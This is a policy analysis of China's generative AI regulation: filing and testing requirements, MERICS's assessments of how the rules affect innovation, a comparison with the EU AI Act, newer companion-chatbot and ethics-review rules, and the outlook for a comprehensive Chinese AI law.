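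A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the 2024 document and took effect on 1 November 2025, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard keeps the 31 risks, the 5 percent threshold and the minimum of 2,000 test questions, and requires a list of at least 10,000 keywords, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

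Companies run the standard's tests themselves or choose an agency to do it. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that passing is necessary but not sufficient, because the authorities then run their own tests. They don't publish the questions or the pass rate.

This is why MERICS's timeline calls the system "a de-facto licensing regime". The Interim Measures refer only to assessment and filing, and cover administrative permits in a separate article. But a company that must satisfy officials before it launches in effect needs their permission. News reports often treat filing and approval as the same. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported the CAC's announcement in April 2025 that 346 services had filed. The headline of TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration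 scheme* (2025) described them as approved.

Not everyone accepts the comparison with licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan described officials withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Both can be right about different companies, because the CAC's lists now separate filed services from registered applications, which use an already filed model and have an easier route. "Licensing" describes what happens to a new public chatbot with its own model, but is too strong a word for a small app built on DeepSeek.

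MERICS's comment on the CAC backing down came too early to take account of any of this. The Diplomat published it on 7 August 2023 and MERICS reposted it two days later, before the rules took effect. Arcesati and Brussee were right that the text was softer, but the regulator soon restored in practice one of the main things it had given up in writing.

### How MERICS's judgement changed

MERICS's analysts were doubtful at first, writing in The Diplomat about the April draft that it "remains to be seen how much longer Chinese AI will thrive", because the Party was obsessed with information control. They thought democracies, though slower to regulate, might eventually give AI a better environment.

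By August 2023 Arcesati and Brussee were less worried, concluding that the rules did not appear likely to kill innovation or discourage private technology firms. They compared chatbots with the Chinese internet, which had grown into a huge digital economy despite censorship, and expected companies to find technical ways to keep most forbidden content out of their models' answers. In its timeline, MERICS later described the first approvals as a sign that censorship was "not an insurmountable obstacle".

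In mid-2024 MERICS again gave the rules more weight. Its *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* blamed China's late start on "heavy state-imposed regulatory requirements", but found that many Chinese models had become competitive despite strict rules on training data and output.

The generative AI rules delayed public releases. Baidu had presented Ernie Bot months before the CAC let it open to the public at the end of August 2023. But the rules cannot explain the whole gap with OpenAI. They were still a draft when the article in The Diplomat called Ernie Bot's debut "underwhelming".

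*China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, July 2025) hardly treats censorship as an obstacle. It found that China was closing in on the United States in models and applications, and that China's main weakness was chips. In March 2025, five of the top 20 models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' blind comparisons, were Chinese, with DeepSeek-R1 in sixth place. On a Chinese-language benchmark, R1 came second to OpenAI's o3-mini.

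Chang and her co-authors also noticed that rules keeping foreign models out of China, together with American restrictions, helped Chinese developers by protecting their home market. Information control can therefore slow a company's launch but also spare it competition from ChatGPT. The earlier pieces had missed this benefit.

Chang and colleagues still worried about other forms of state control, and warned that Beijing might not keep supporting open models, on which much of China's progress had depended. China had blocked Hugging Face, the main international platform for sharing AI models, and some DeepSeek employees were reportedly under travel restrictions.

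### Was MERICS right about innovation?

The August 2023 forecast has held up well. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and use, are Chinese. They are some months behind the strongest American models, but Chinese firms have clearly not stopped innovating.

The number of services has grown quickly too. The CAC had accepted 117 filings by the end of March 2024, 190 by August 2024, 346 by March 2025 and 1,245 by the end of October 2026. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they include car assistants as well as major chatbots, and the authorities do not publish unsuccessful attempts. Bit Wise reports that the Chinese technology site 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 percent had filed successfully. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public, so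 the models without successful filings were not necessarily all waiting for approval.

It is harder to say why the forecast came true. MERICS stressed the exemption for systems closed to the public, but DeepSeek and Ernie Bot, two of the best-known successes, are public services that went through the filing process. The exemption let companies experiment before launch, which must have helped. So did the talent, private money and foreign open-source software that Chang and colleagues describe. We can't tell from this how good Chinese models would be without the rules.

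The success did not come from Beijing relaxing political control. In a University of Tokyo discussion paper, Ito and Takaguchi measured how often models avoided sensitive questions. Their results suggested that Chinese developers wanted both better scores on ordinary benchmarks and political acceptability, which they sought by having models avoid such questions, while non-Chinese developers aimed mainly at the benchmarks. The measurements date from 2024, before DeepSeek-R1, so they don't show how often today's models refuse. They do show that a model can be evasive about Chinese politics and still be very good at mathematics or programming, a possibility that the MERICS analysts' article on the April draft underestimated.

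Zhang goes further than MERICS, arguing that the Interim Measures and local AI laws offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to industry that the state wants growth. She thinks this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European competitors, but also raises the risk of accidents if the rules fall behind the technology. The changes to the draft give her argument some support. The final version dropped the ban on profiling users and the protection against addiction for adults, and it weakened the duty to ensure accurate data to a duty to try to do so.

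The rules are strict on political content, though. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* points out that providers have to censor prohibited material whether or not this is technically feasible. That takes staff, test questions, keyword lists and repeated retraining. A Taipei Times column (October 2023) acknowledged the cost and uncertainty of approval but doubted that they would deter rich technology giants. This is convincing for Baidu, but much less so for a start-up that has to pay its engineers while it waits for approval.

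Experts and officials in China evidently thought the burden on companies was real. MERICS's *China Industries* (2024) reported that in spring 2024 leading experts working on proposals for an AI law suggested easing developers' compliance costs. That August the head of the CAC promised to improve the filing process and reduce its cost to companies. According to Bit Wise, some firms might concentrate on business customers or launch abroad first, because services offered to the public in China faced much higher hurdles.

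Zhang is therefore most persuasive on consumer protection and general safety, while her critics are most persuasive on censorship. MERICS was right that the combination would not stop Chinese AI from advancing. In its August 2023 comment, it gave less attention to the disadvantages for users, who got capable chatbots that avoid certain subjects and fewer rights than the draft had offered.

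## How do China's rules compare with the EU AI Act, and will China pass a single AI law?

MERICS compared Chinese and European AI rules mainly in two publications, from 2021 and 2023. Both compared Chinese rules with European plans, because the EU AI Act was still a draft and did not become law until 2024.

### MERICS's comparisons with Europe

In her 2021 study, Arcesati saw enough common ground for Europe to engage with China. The science ministry's principles closely resembled EU guidelines, and both sides wanted safe self-driving cars. China had also signed the G20's non-binding AI principles. But she thought the Party's emphasis on stability was incompatible with an approach based on human rights, and warned Europeans to treat Beijing's statements on AI ethics "with great caution".

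Her advice was mostly about research and foreign policy. MERICS recommended strict ethical standards for joint projects with Chinese partners, and export controls to keep European hardware, software and research out of abusive systems. It also recommended that Europe oppose China's use and export of AI for surveillance.

By spring 2023 Arcesati and Chang thought Europe might have something to learn from China. They wrote in The Diplomat that ChatGPT had caught the drafters of the AI Act off guard, while China already had rules on deep synthesis and a draft on generative AI. (MERICS lists what is apparently the same article as "China outpaces Europe in regulating generative AI – on CCP terms".) Beijing moved fast partly to protect its censorship and partly because nobody could challenge it, at a speed they called "unthinkable in countries governed by rule of law". Still, they thought some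 of the duties on providers could offer democracies "food for thought". The duties they described included labelling AI content, protecting personal data, using accurate training data and preventing discriminatory output.

Labelling was a good choice, though the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already required people to disclose deepfakes. The duty to guarantee accurate data was a worse choice, since the CAC itself weakened it three months after publishing the draft.

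The comparison of speed is also a little unfair to Europe. China regulated chatbots first because its ministries face few checks and could issue their three sets of rules without the legislature. The AI Act is a law that the European Parliament and the member states had to agree on, and it took just over three years from proposal to adoption. China hasn't produced an AI law quickly either. It announced in 2023 that it would draft one, and in late 2026 it still hadn't published an official draft.

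### The AI Act in December 2026

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, described the four levels in the draft, which the final version kept:

- The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring.
- High-risk uses, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, must meet requirements before and after they go on the market.
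- Limited-risk systems, including most chatbots, mainly have to be transparent.
- Everything else, which is most AI, faces only voluntary measures.

Negotiators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

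These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

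An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives both dates. As of December 2026, the EU can act against the developer of a large chatbot model, but a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants has another year before the high-risk duties apply.

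### One broad law and several narrow ones

The usual contrast between the two systems comes from the Carnegie Endowment, not MERICS. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan called the EU's approach "horizontal", because one law covers many uses of AI, and China's "vertical", because each set of rules targets one application. For example, a duty not to overwork delivery drivers makes sense for an algorithm that dispatches couriers but not for a deepfake tool.

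They also stressed that neither system is purely broad or purely narrow. The AI Act leaves precise requirements to technical standards, while China uses the same algorithm registry for several sets of rules. A broad law is predictable but can be too general, while narrow rules fit their subject but can add up to an expensive patchwork. The two Carnegie authors saw another problem in China, where some duties are so vague that regulators can demand almost any change.

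The contrast has weakened since 2023. The EU's Digital Omnibus added a narrow ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people.

Legal scholars who have compared the texts also find convergence. China and the EU both now regulate algorithms in their own right, and they use similar language on transparency, automated decisions and recommendation systems. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. China's Recommendation Provisions had introduced a similar choice a few months earlier. The scholars warn that such rules are hard to transplant between different political systems. A right to criticise the regulator's decision in public, for example, does not work the same way in China and the EU, although a right to switch off profiling can.

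### One chatbot in Shanghai and Berlin

Suppose a company trains its own model and, in December 2026, releases a chatbot to the public in both cities that writes text and generates images. For China, the table draws on the rules described earlier and on The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), an overview by lawyers. For the EU, it draws on the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

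| | Shanghai | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before launch | Officials test the model and must accept the filing | No official approval for an ordinary chatbot |
| Content | Must uphold "core socialist values"; no content that subverts the state or harms its image | No general political limits in the AI Act; bans on certain practices, including nudification; ordinary law on defamation, hate speech and copyright |
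| Labels | Visible labels and hidden ones in the metadata | A machine-readable mark on output; users must know that they are talking to AI |
| User remedies | Complaints to the company or the regulator; lawsuits | Complaints to national authorities; lawsuits, including for compensation under the GDPR |
| Penalties | Suspension; for serious privacy breaches, up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most breaches, or 7 percent for banned practices |
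| Who oversees the regulator | The Party leadership; courts can review individual penalties | EU and national courts; elected parliaments |

The largest practical difference is that officials in Shanghai examine a product before anyone can use it, while in Berlin a company can launch without permission and the authorities step in later if something looks wrong. A harmful model could therefore reach users in Berlin before any official has examined it, while a harmless one may be delayed in Shanghai because it answers a few political questions badly. Foreign companies can pass Shanghai's review. In July 2026 the city added Apple Intelligence to its filed services, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *全国人大常委会将推进制定备案审查专门法律* (2026).

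Suppose a user asks for a realistic picture of the country's leader asleep at a summit. The company in Shanghai has good reason to block it, because the Interim Measures forbid content that harms the country's image. The AI Act doesn't forbid the picture, but a newspaper that published it would have to disclose that it was artificial. If the picture was obviously a joke, the newspaper could do this in a way that didn't spoil it.

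China's labelling rules are more complete than the AI Act's because they also bind users and platforms. The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes does not cover people acting privately, and the Act doesn't require platforms to check every upload, although the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks from deepfakes. China's duty on platforms is a better candidate for European policymakers to borrow than the accuracy rule that MERICS's analysts mentioned in 2023.

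Chinese users and rights holders can also win in court against companies. The Legal 500 describes a case about the superhero Ultraman in which a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform may be liable if it profits from copyright infringement and fails to take reasonable precautions. The Beijing Internet Court ruled that facial data in face-swapping apps is protected personal information. False answers are harder to sue over. Chinese law makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but in China's first case on AI "hallucination", the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service rather than a product.

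There is much less legal recourse against the state. A company can sue over a fine, but Chinese courts cannot strike down departmental rules. The CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, China's leader. Yicai reported in September 2026 that the legislature had been studying a law to unify how public bodies review rules and other official documents. Such a law could make checks inside the party-state more consistent, but it wouldn't create an independent check. In the EU, a company can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a Commission fine.

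### Narrower Chinese rules since 2025

Chinese regulators have kept writing rules for particular uses. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules on companion chatbots, which imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. MERICS described the draft mainly as a way to protect children. If a conversation turned to self-harm or violence, a human operator would have to step in and the company would have to notify the child's guardian. The final measures took effect in July 2026, according to The Legal 500. They require providers to make clear that the companion is AI, guard against emotional dependence and avoid manipulating users.

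New ethics rules reach further into companies. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them on 3 April 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial translation. (The Legal 500 says they took effect in March.) Universities and companies that work on AI must set up ethics committees. For a project that may pose ethical risks, the procedure is:

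1. The project leader submits a plan that covers the algorithm, the data sources and the likely users, with a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
2. The committee, or an outside service centre, decides within 30 days whether to approve the project, require changes or reject it.
3. Projects on a special government list also go to experts chosen by the authorities, who have another 30 days.
4. The committee reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year, or every six months for those on the list.

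These rules cover research and development, which the Interim Measures exempt when the public has no access to the system. They also address the gap that Arcesati found in 2021 between companies' ethics codes and their practice. Geopolitechs compares the process to official approval. That comparison seems too strong for ordinary projects, because the company's own committee usually judges them first. The rules require that the committee be able to work independently, but its members may still hesitate to reject a product that their employer wants to sell.

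Other changes add AI provisions to existing laws. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article that supports AI innovation and calls for ethical norms and risk prevention, but sets no detailed duties for companies. In August 2026 lawmakers began reviewing a new chapter on autonomous vehicles in the Road Traffic Safety Law, covering their use on public roads, traffic violations and insurance, according to Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026).

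Enforcement has also become more active. The Legal 500 reports that in April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against AI services that had skipped filing, labelled content badly or spread false information. In June the CAC opened a platform where the public can report violations.

### Xi Jinping on loss of control

Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

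Arcesati noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that Xi had referred more specifically to "loss of control" (失控), which she took to mean AI systems that go wrong. She knew of no earlier time he had mentioned this risk for AI in particular. The ministry's English summary doesn't contain the phrase, but it may have left it out.

Arcesati was cautious about what Xi's speech meant, since "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks might show concern about flaws in how models are designed. But neither the speech nor other signals made clear that China's leaders share international AI safety researchers' worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. An essay published a day earlier in the Party's main theory journal pointed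 to a broader idea, preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati left open whether the speech would lead to more technical safety research or a "tighter regulatory grip on the industry".

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, was more confident in the same forum. She expected tighter regulation, most likely more pre-release testing of what models can do and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another consultancy, argued that Beijing takes the safety of the models themselves more seriously now that they are close to the frontier, but still imposes only modest requirements on them.

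Arcesati's caution seems right so far. The companion and ethics rules were under way before the speech, so they can't be a response to it. A Chinese rule requiring developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities, as the AI Act does for models with systemic risk, would be better evidence of a response.

### The AI law that China keeps announcing

A few months after ChatGPT came out, the State Council "quietly announced" that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The *Forum* discusses a model law that a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in August 2023. The model law includes a dedicated AI regulator, separate duties for foundation models (large models on which others build applications) and licences for high-risk activities. Scholars at China University of Political Science and Law wrote another draft, with duties based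 on risk and fuller rules on liability. A draft from Zhejiang University followed in October 2026. None of these drafts has legal force.

The official plans leave it unclear whether China will pass a single AI law. In the preface to its 2026 plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". But the plan lists 14 draft laws to submit to the legislature and 28 more in preparation, and none is an AI law, as the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows. The legislature's own plan is for the relevant bodies to research and draft AI legislation, with a review "as circumstances allow" (视情), according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

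Officials pressed harder for an AI law later in the year. In July a spokesman for the state planning commission promised to speed it up, according to Sina's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another official at the commission, promised faster work on "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, alongside laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the legislature ratified the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body in Shanghai. People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists several laws adopted that day, but no AI law.

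Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the same academy that led the 2023 model law, makes a respectable argument for waiting. He told Legal Daily that AI is used in such different industries that a single law could easily become too general. Sector-specific rules, court cases and local experiments would give lawmakers something to work from. In his view, the time for a national law depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules. These conditions are sensible but open-ended, because AI will probably still be changing quickly whenever lawmakers ask whether they understand it.

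China will probably pass a single AI law eventually, but not soon. Chinese laws normally need three readings, and AI legislation had not reached its first by early November 2026, so passing one even in 2027 would be quick. The government can easily wait because the CAC can already stop a public chatbot.

When it comes, the law will probably build on the existing rules rather than replace them. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan suggested this in 2023, pointing out that China had regulated the internet piece by piece before it passed the Cybersecurity Law. Zhi wants to move algorithm filing, transparency and security assessments from departmental rules into higher-level law. Ministries can set only small fines in their own rules, but a national law could expose companies to fines closer to those in the AI Act.
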